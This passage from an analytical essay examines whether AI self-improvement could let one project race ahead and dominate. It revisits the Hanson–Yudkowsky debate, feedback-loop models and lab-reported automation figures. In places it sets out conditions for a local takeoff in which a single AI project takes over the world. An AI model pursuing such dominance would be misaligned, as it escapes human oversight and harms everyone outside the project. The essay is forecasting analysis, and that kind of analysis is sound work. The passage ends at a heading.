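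Trammell gives no measurements of how alike the copies' ideas are. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues collect are instead about how well AI does research. Si and colleagues found that people rated AI's research ideas highly compared with humans' ideas, while Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution. A high rating for one idea doesn't show how many different ideas a thousand copies would produce.

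Trammell expects the problem to shrink, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain. He thinks that with enough further training, a team of AIs could become more varied than a human team of the same size. Outside researchers may also become less varied if they come to rely on the same few models, and a project would then gain less from consulting them.

### Knowledge that other people hold

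In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general argument for needing other people. He was writing against central planning, the idea that a government board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. He argued that nobody could gather all the necessary knowledge in one mind, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and much of it is hard to put into words. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers like peppermint ice cream, and a haulier knows which lorry is travelling half empty.

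Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both parts of this argument. It can turn more local knowledge into data by reading old records or learning from recordings of skilled workers at work. It can also take in far more information at once than a human planner. In their model of a firm, local managers should own the shops and equipment if their knowledge can't be transferred. Once it can be, head office has more reason to take over, and that reason grows stronger as head office becomes able to process more information.

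Some companies began centralizing decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

Both companies were learning from sales in their own outlets, but an AI project does not own the world's shops, hospitals and factories. It would have to buy their data, persuade them to use its product or do without. Hospitals and manufacturers that see it as a future competitor may refuse to share what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons some decisions would stay local, including rare situations with little data and customers with unusual tastes. They expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy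 as AI improves.

The project may need much less of this knowledge for AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an answer works. AI research has the same advantage, since a copy can make a change, run the result and see whether it helped. Biology depends much more on slow and expensive tests in the physical world.

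A project could therefore improve AI rapidly without learning much about anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce things of economic value, and show that narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. Such a project might beat everybody at AI research and still depend on outsiders for what it needs to know about the rest of the economy.

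### "Dreams of Autarky"

In an essay on self-sufficiency, which he quoted at length in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson proposed a test of whether people really want independence. Colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to make self-sufficient than colonies in space, yet hardly anyone seems interested in building them. He also gave three conditions for a local takeoff: progress in some area of technology must depend only on advances within that area, a small group must be able to keep producing those advances, and they must be enough to let the group more or less take over the world.

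In the comments, Hanson distinguished automation from self-sufficiency. A factory can run without workers and still buy its parts from elsewhere, so each group might automate the stage of production it does best and trade with the others. Yudkowsky replied that sending information costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer does its own hard calculations instead of passing them to distant specialised machines. He admitted that this example proved nothing. It is also weaker now, because people routinely send questions to AI models that run on specialised chips in distant data centres.

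AI developers are a good example of the arrangement Hanson described. They automate more and more of their own research but buy chips that other companies design and make. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that the current trend will lead to a system able to develop its own successor, but only "given enough compute".

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms each year cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it had been, while the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. If better algorithms and more computing are interchangeable, algorithms account for a little over 40% of the combined growth, measured in doublings, and the added computing from chips accounts for the rest. Tadepalli uses a similar figure, 46%, for the share of growth in METR's time horizon that comes from software.

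A project that could buy no more chips would have to improve its algorithms about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast to keep up its old pace. A large number of automated researchers could seemingly do that easily, but better algorithms may not be of much use without more chips. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on the amount of computing. Other studies find much faster progress, so this estimate is at the pessimistic end of the range. If it is right, a project with a fixed supply of chips would gain far less from extra research than past progress suggests.

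The loss of revenue in Hanson's premise 4 would also make it harder for a project to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns more income, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. Even if investors replaced the revenue that a secret project gave up, suppliers would still decide how many chips it got. Cunningham and colleagues add that electricity or capital may limit the growth of computing. Mass-producing physical goods raises further difficulties, which affect the whole economy.

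### The tenfold ceiling

All these limits leave some part of the work moving at the pace of the outside world. If a fraction *f* of the work proceeds at that pace and the project does the rest *m* times as fast, its total speed is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*m*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large *m* becomes, the speed can't exceed 1/*f*.

| Work at the outside pace | *m* = 10 | *m* = 100 | *m* = 1,000 | No limit on *m* |
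|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If 10% of the necessary work has to wait for outsiders, a project with infinitely many copies can work at most ten times as fast as before.

If foom means making twenty years of progress in two weeks, the project would have to go about 520 times as fast, so less than 0.2% of the work could proceed at the outside pace. That is a very demanding condition for a project that buys its chips and electricity. Making the same progress in two years needs a tenfold speed-up, which is exactly the ceiling for a project that depends on outsiders for 10% of the work. The ceiling is therefore a strong objection to a takeover within weeks, but a much weaker one to a takeover over two years, a timescale that Yudkowsky said his argument would survive.

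The formula also assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In Tadepalli's model, people move to the remaining tasks, as they do in Clancy's, but extra work on some tasks can also partly compensate for too little on others. If AI does 90% of the tasks and every task is strictly essential, his ceiling is also tenfold. If σ between tasks is 0.61, the value in his main estimate, the ceiling rises to about 370-fold. Like the estimates for experiments, this result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

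The share of research tasks that only people can do can also shrink. If that share is 10%, and one more doubling of AI's time horizon automates 60% of those tasks, 4% remain and the strict ceiling rises from 10 to 25. METR found that the horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023. Davidson and colleagues' result on incomplete automation rests on the same idea. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors.

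Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. How much this friction holds back a single project depends largely on whether it comes from tasks a better model could take over or from things others own, such as a chip factory or a hospital's records.

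## How much AI has sped up AI research inside laboratories

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008, nobody could measure the research multiplier or the feedback factor *k*, because no AI did research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on the work their models do in-house. These figures measure neither quantity directly, and most come from companies that sell the models described. But with one outside review, they allow rough estimates of both.

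### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means AL4, at which Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large pieces of the work under close direction. Over 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, but none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

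Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which miss whatever people decide in conversation or work out alone. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledged that laboratories have no standard way to make such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

The company also counted about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they worked as many hours as 90,000 people on eight-hour days. But the count does not measure how useful those hours were, because an agent can spend a long time on something trivial, repeat another agent's work, or wait for an experiment to finish.

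OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using over $7,000.

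OpenAI also said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Between January and July, agents' success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Other attempts failed, so agents finished fewer than half of the tasks of that length unaided. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes.

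High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' work when OpenAI sorted their output by type. In January the agents mostly wrote code, and they have since taken on much more technical support and monitoring of training runs. This mix of work fits the word "intern" quite well. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than its figures for code and experiments.

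### Can the agents do research?

Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the conferences, however. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. If that result holds up outside Anthropic, it matters more than the code figures, because choosing what to try next is the part of research the intern leaves to people.

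### Code written, work led and speed

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits early in 2025. Each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures the speed of research, which may not even have doubled.

Suppose engineers write 100 lines of code a day and AI adds 400. AI then writes 80% of the code, and total output is five times as large. If an AI-written line is worth only a tenth of a human one, the day's work is worth 140 human lines, so the team is 1.4 times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with little value.

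People also have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

The share of work that Claude leads is hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because nobody might have bothered to do some of the work it leads without it.

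A laboratory's rate of progress depends on everything it uses, including the chips it buys and the ideas its staff read about, so the rate can rise without any help from AI in doing the research.

The inside share is a different quantity again. It is the fraction of a laboratory's progress that the laboratory made itself, whether people or machines did the work. A laboratory whose AI did all its research would still have an inside share of 10% if the other 90% of its progress came from outsiders, and a laboratory without any AI researchers could have a much higher share.

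### How much faster progress has become

The clearest recorded acceleration in AI progress began too early for automated researchers to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, grew about 90% faster from April 2024 onward than before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

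Then Mythos Preview scored far above the previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's estimate of how much faster its models were improving depended heavily on where it split the data. Splitting at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 1.86-fold rise in growth, from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year. Splitting at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, gave a 4.28-fold rise. A slope based on so few models can't show whether the change is lasting or one model was unusually good.

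Anthropic found that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If "productivity" means how fast each person works, Redwood Research thinks a 40-fold gain would speed up progress far more than twofold, and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough to double the pace.

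The disagreement matters even if everyone accepts the fourfold figure. Suppose overall speed rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed. If researchers must work 40 times as fast to double overall speed, a fourfold gain in their speed multiplies overall speed by 1.3, whereas if they need to work only five times as fast, it multiplies overall speed by 1.8. The fourfold figure is also doubtful. It comes from the survey that Cunningham and colleagues thought too optimistic, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive.

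Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had promised evaluators access comparable to its employees'. From August to October 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

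METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

This is the best available evidence on the research multiplier, *m*, because outsiders made the estimate using inside data. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That speedup equals 1 + *s*(*m* − 1), where *s* is the inside share, so the value of *m* depends on *s*.

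| Inside share before | Research multiplier needed | Inside share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 45% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 42% | 2.9 | 68% |
| 100% | 1.8 | 100% |

The 42% row attributes all improvements in algorithms to Anthropic and all growth in computing to outsiders. The first row is implausible, because agents that need this much supervision have not made Anthropic's research 81 times as productive. Either Anthropic's inside share was already well above 1%, or outsiders sped up too and passed on some of their gains. The table holds outsiders' progress constant and treats well-specified tasks as all of AI progress, so it probably overstates both the multiplier and the change in the inside share.

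### The feedback loop in the September 2026 model

A twofold speed-up could be the start of runaway acceleration or a one-time gain, and Cunningham and colleagues built their model to tell which. They measure the efficiency of algorithms, *A*, by how little computing a developer needs to train an AI model of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing needed to match the pre-training performance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of about 700.

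The loop consists of two production functions, which relate inputs to outputs. In the first, human researchers, existing algorithms and AI capabilities produce improvements in algorithms. In the second, algorithms and the computing power used for training produce AI capabilities. Better algorithms therefore make AI more capable, which leads to further improvements in algorithms.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Let

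- *p* be the response of new improvements to existing algorithms,
- *q* be the response of new improvements to AI capabilities,
- *u* be the response of AI capabilities to algorithms.

Progress accelerates without more people or chips if

*p* + *qu* > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the amount of new improvement divided by the existing level. If algorithms get 1% better, the amount of new improvement must also rise by 1% to keep the growth rate steady, and by more than 1% to increase it. Without AI researchers, *q* is zero, so *p* alone would have to exceed 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *p* is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research.

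The link from AI capabilities to new improvements, *q*, has two parts. Capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces improvements. Splitting *q* into these parts and rearranging gives the three quantities whose product plays the role of *k*.

The first quantity is the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort, because laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. The return is therefore about 1.

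The second is how much capabilities respond to better algorithms. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, which makes this response about 6.5 in the model's units. That figure comes from data on computing, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms is as good as doubling the computing.

The 15% threshold for the third quantity follows from these two, because *k* reaches 1 when each extra index point raises research effort by about 1/6.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. They would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive for the loop to sustain itself.

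Other inputs give very different values of *k*. The table shows it for three estimates of the productivity gain and three of the yearly improvement in algorithms, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

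All three rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The lowest is for small models, the middle one is for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), and the highest is for the whole process of building a model. Only the most optimistic combination exceeds 1, and it fits poorly with other data. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while training computing grew four- to fivefold, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year, but it rose by about 15 a year before the Mythos jump. Assuming a weaker response of capabilities, to match the actual rate, would lower the 1.18 to about 0.7.

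The biggest uncertainty is how much more capable AI increases research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added about 17%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. They expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

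They ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. One of OpenAI's disclosures suggests that chips for experiments are scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, Astra, in August, the computing used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, apparently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

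Even a *k* above 1 might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think AI is very likely to help with some parts of training more than others.

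### An estimate for full automation

Chan and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop would be once AI did all the research. They rely on central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress. Much of the difference between these estimates and the current *k* of about 0.6 arises because they address different questions. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers, whereas on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling it today raises research effort by only about 48%.

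If that link is 0.56 today and the return under full automation is about 1.4, the average for the three fields Ho and Whitfill studied, the current *k* would be about 0.8. This combination is rough because Chan and colleagues count growth in researchers alone, while Cunningham and colleagues also count chips. But it suggests that *k* could pass 1 well before AI did all the research. Chan and colleagues also judge that current gains are below the threshold and approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

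The 90% credible intervals for Ho and Whitfill's estimates in the three fields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a loop that dies out. The average implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output at any given moment, whereas economists usually expect some duplicated effort. A likely reason is that computing grew at the same time and the method credited some of its effect to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates too high. But most such estimates ignore improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make them too low.

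### Fast progress without a runaway

Rapid progress is poor evidence about *k* in either direction. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number, which he calls the recursive reproduction number. It is

χ*a*/σ,

where *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose *a* is 2 and σ is 1.25. If half of the benefit survives, the number is 0.8 and improvements die out. If three-quarters survives, it is 1.2 and they build on one another. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by reviewing code faster, with no better model.

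In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing the strength of the feedback. A laboratory can advance very quickly while its feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and one whose feedback has just become self-sustaining may look much like any other.

How long each round of improvement takes also limits the speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a fixed six months between an improvement and the better research it leads to, the resulting gains can't double faster than about every ten months, however many researchers the project has. A foom over weeks would need much shorter rounds or far stronger feedback than anyone has measured.

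Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Runaway improvement would then depend on both laboratories, and one that stopped learning from the other would fall back to 0.6.

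## Whether competitors would speed up as much as the leader

Burtsev's two laboratories keep improving only because each learns from the other. Hanson's argument depends on rivals learning from the leader in much the same way. His premise 3 is that feedback that speeds up one project speeds up the rest of the world nearly as much. His premise 4 is that a project loses income if it closes itself off to prevent this.

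### What keeps competitors close together

In *Friendliness Factors* (November 2008), Hanson listed fifteen things that affect how far the winner of a contest gets ahead of the others. Of these, leaked information, shared standards and mutual dependence most clearly narrow the gap in AI.

Rivals can learn from an AI developer in several ways. Researchers publish papers and move to other firms, and anyone with an account can study a released product. A rival can also *distil* a model by training its own model on the other's answers. Distillation became a political issue in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that within a week the White House stepped up its accusations against Chinese firms and hinted at sanctions.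 Developers who object to distillation accuse rivals of breaking their terms of service, not of infringing copyright, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). A leader therefore has weak legal means of preventing distillation.

A leak does little for a rival that can't use what it learns, so shared standards matter. Most leading developers train transformers with similar software on similar chips, so a method that works in one laboratory has a good chance of working in another. Firms also depend on each other as suppliers, and Hanson says that when they buy from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. If one developer's success pays for a better generation of Nvidia chips, its rivals can buy them too. Hanson also included firms that own shares in each other. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic while building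 models of their own, so they have less reason to mind if Anthropic wins.

Other factors on the list widen the gap. Winning once may make it easier to win again, or a competitor may seize a resource that is easy to defend. When there are many competitors, the best is further ahead of the average but closer to the runner-up.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and suggested more. He said that competitors with very different designs will get more varied results, and that they will share less if they think they are racing for one great prize than if they expect steady returns. He added that governments may limit the winner's power, and competitors may make binding agreements to divide the proceeds. He cared most about "recursivity", his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes input. Hanson added many of these to his list, but he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he did not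 see why AIs would gain more from past wins than a human team of toolmakers does.

### Yudkowsky's three cases

On 29 November 2008 Hanson warned against treating new technologies as total wars. If each side believes that the other will hoard every advance and fight to the end, both sides will do so, and the belief makes itself true. Yudkowsky replied by dividing technologies into three cases:

- *Smooth*: progress is gradual enough that nobody wins outright, even if nobody shares.
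- *Steep*: if competitors keep their advances to themselves, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they share, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate.
- *Cliffs*: progress comes in jumps or is naturally hard to share. Competitors may trade everything they know up to some date, and then one of them makes a further discovery that lets it take over the world. Or one of them may leave the trading group, keep watching what the others publish, and add private advances of its own.

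He said that expectations can fulfil themselves only when the ground is steep. Nanotechnology was probably steep, in his view, but AI had cliffs.

Hanson answered that people can see any technology as winner-take-all just because they expect others to. He said that anyone who claims AI is far more so than any earlier technology needs a very good argument that doesn't rest on such expectations, and that he had not yet seen one. This was fair, since Yudkowsky had called AI winner-take-all without showing why. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction comes closest to a reason, because a project whose feedback factor passes 1 before anyone else's has found something like a cliff.

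In the same post, Hanson himself described how one group could pull ahead suddenly. He wrote that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already far cheaper than human workers. If computers were still expensive, emulations would replace workers gradually as prices fell. The same reasoning applies to automated researchers. If the last thing developers need is more chips, they will improve together as they buy them, but if it is an idea, the first developer to have it can use it at once on chips it already owns.

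### Why the leading country does not pull away

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that knowledge crossing borders keeps the leading country from getting further and further ahead. If knowledge makes it easier to find more knowledge, the country that knows most should otherwise grow fastest. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already discovered. Gaps have grown much wider between societies that exchanged little, such as Europe and the Americas before 1492. A wide gap also grew between early humans and chimpanzees, which could not exchange genes.

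An AI project would pull away from its competitors if its knowledge stayed inside it, as genes stay inside a species. Yudkowsky described the conditions that would make this happen. AI designs would differ so much that a system could relearn something from raw data more easily than copy it from a rival. A few leading projects would publish little. One of them would pass a feedback factor of 1 through a basic improvement that nobody else had, and its AI would spread onto more hardware without splitting into parts with separate goals. The AI's abilities would jump late in the process, so a rival seven days behind might be too far behind to matter.

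In the global takeoff he describes, the opposite is mostly true. Laggards catch up cheaply, and owners earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it.

The evidence to late 2026 is mixed. There are only a few leading developers, and they keep a lot secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes measurements from the first stage of training as closely guarded trade secrets. But AI designs have converged, and the best estimates of the feedback factor are still below 1. Yudkowsky already respected Hanson's argument for convergence in 2013. He took the global scenario more seriously after noticing that chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code.

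He still leaned towards a local takeoff, because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else. His extreme example, which he didn't consider plausible, was a trick that produces superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds after someone finds it. No rival would find the same trick in that time, no matter how similar the projects' designs were or how open their research was. The example is logically sound, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the size of the returns.

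Yudkowsky also noted that a global takeoff might leave most people out, because software improvements can pass from one AI to another but not into human brains. Hanson's premise 3 is therefore more plausible for rival AI developers than for the rest of the economy.

### Christiano and the slightly worse AI

Paul Christiano, who revived some of Hanson's arguments in 2018, gave a different reason to expect rivals to keep up. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, people will have built AIs that are merely good at it. The leading project will then compete with researchers whose AI systems are nearly as good as its own, rather than with unaided humans. The team in a basement that Yudkowsky imagined would have a huge advantage only if no one else had a similar AI.

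In 2022 Christiano expected AI to improve AI much as people do, by trying many things and taking small steps, so firms could pick up its discoveries as they pick up other research. He thought a single innovation might cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, but not 100. He also predicted that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other work, and probably about a trillion.

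That prediction has held up reasonably well. METR estimated that Anthropic was close to that point in October 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. Other developers also earn a lot, and customers presumably gain more than they pay. AI is at least widely useful before any takeoff, as Christiano expected.

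Christiano's argument depends on a small difference in ability making a small difference in usefulness. People who share Yudkowsky's view answer that some abilities arrive all at once. Humans developed nearly all of the sciences within a few centuries, without needing a separate brain module for each. Similarly, an AI that can do original work in one science might soon be able to do it in all of them. If so, an AI just short of that point would be far less useful than one just past it, and rivals with nearly as good systems could still be a long way behind.

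### What a lead is worth

*Lead time* is how long rivals take to reach the capability that the leader has now. If capability doubles every *D* months and rivals are *L* months behind, the leader is ahead of them by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

| Lead time | Doubles every year | Every 4 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 | 170,000 |
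| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 | 1.5 billion |

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the runner-up at roughly today's pace, and 16 times as capable if capability doubles every month. The largest multiples are unrealistic, since progress would reach some physical limit first, but the pattern explains why Yudkowsky thought a seven-day lead might be enough. If capability doubled every twelve hours at the end of a takeoff, a week would contain 14 doublings, and the leader would be about 16,000 times as capable as the runner-up.

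If a leader's rivals are all equally capable, it can outdo them combined only if it is more capable than each of them by a factor larger than their number. If it had ten rivals, each four months behind, its capability would need to double at least every 1.2 months.

The formula treats the lead time *L* as fixed, although it may shrink as research speeds up. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path without learning from each other, and one started four months later. The follower is always where the leader was four months ago, so the gap in capability widens whenever progress accelerates. Now suppose the follower copies each improvement, and automated researchers speed up the research work that copying takes. If all research goes ten times as fast, the lead time falls from four months to 12 days and the factor stays at 2.

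Premise 3, which is about the laboratory that copies, would fail to the extent that copying depends on steps that automated researchers can't speed up, such as waiting for a rival to release its model, hiring someone who knows how the model works, or getting chips delivered.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, is a rough measure of the lead that proprietary models have. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found a longer lag, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai as the best open model. If capability doubles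 every four months, a lag of three to seven months puts a model behind by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware, Mozilla also calculated that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 15 months. But METR's own doubling time, 131 days, is shorter than Mozilla's figure for closed models. At that rate, catching up would take nearly four years. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

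Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring the gap with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era of models. A test that was hard in 2024 may be easy for every current model and make them all look alike. The gap also varies between current tests. RedMonk found Kimi K3 third on a coding benchmark and tenth on a test of more practical work.

Publishing the weights does not make a model useful to everyone either. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 requires at least 64 AI chips, so most people who can download the model cannot run it. On the same index, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top.

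This source of leaks may also be shrinking. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to do so with Llama 3.1. Its later model, Muse Spark, is closed. RedMonk found that such delays have generally grown longer, and that developers now delay more often for commercial reasons than for safety.

Closed rivals are probably closer to each other than open models are to the best closed ones. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for most of a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Over the next twelve months, models from Google and xAI also ranked first. No developer has since made an early lead in public rankings permanent.

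Computing power is also divided among several owners. If the world had the equivalent of very roughly 15 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.7 million were about 11% of them. Suppose rivals used the other 89% with methods four months older. Since algorithms have roughly tripled in efficiency each year, OpenAI would get 1.44 times as much work from each chip as its rivals, raising its effective share to about 15%. To match everyone else combined, it would need algorithms eight times as efficient as theirs. A four-month lead would give it that advantage only if efficiency doubled every 40 days, compared with every seven and a half months now.

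This calculation probably understates the leader's position in AI research, because much of the outside computing runs advertising systems or serves customers. A developer's share of all research computing would be a better measure, but companies seldom publish how much of their computing goes to research.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

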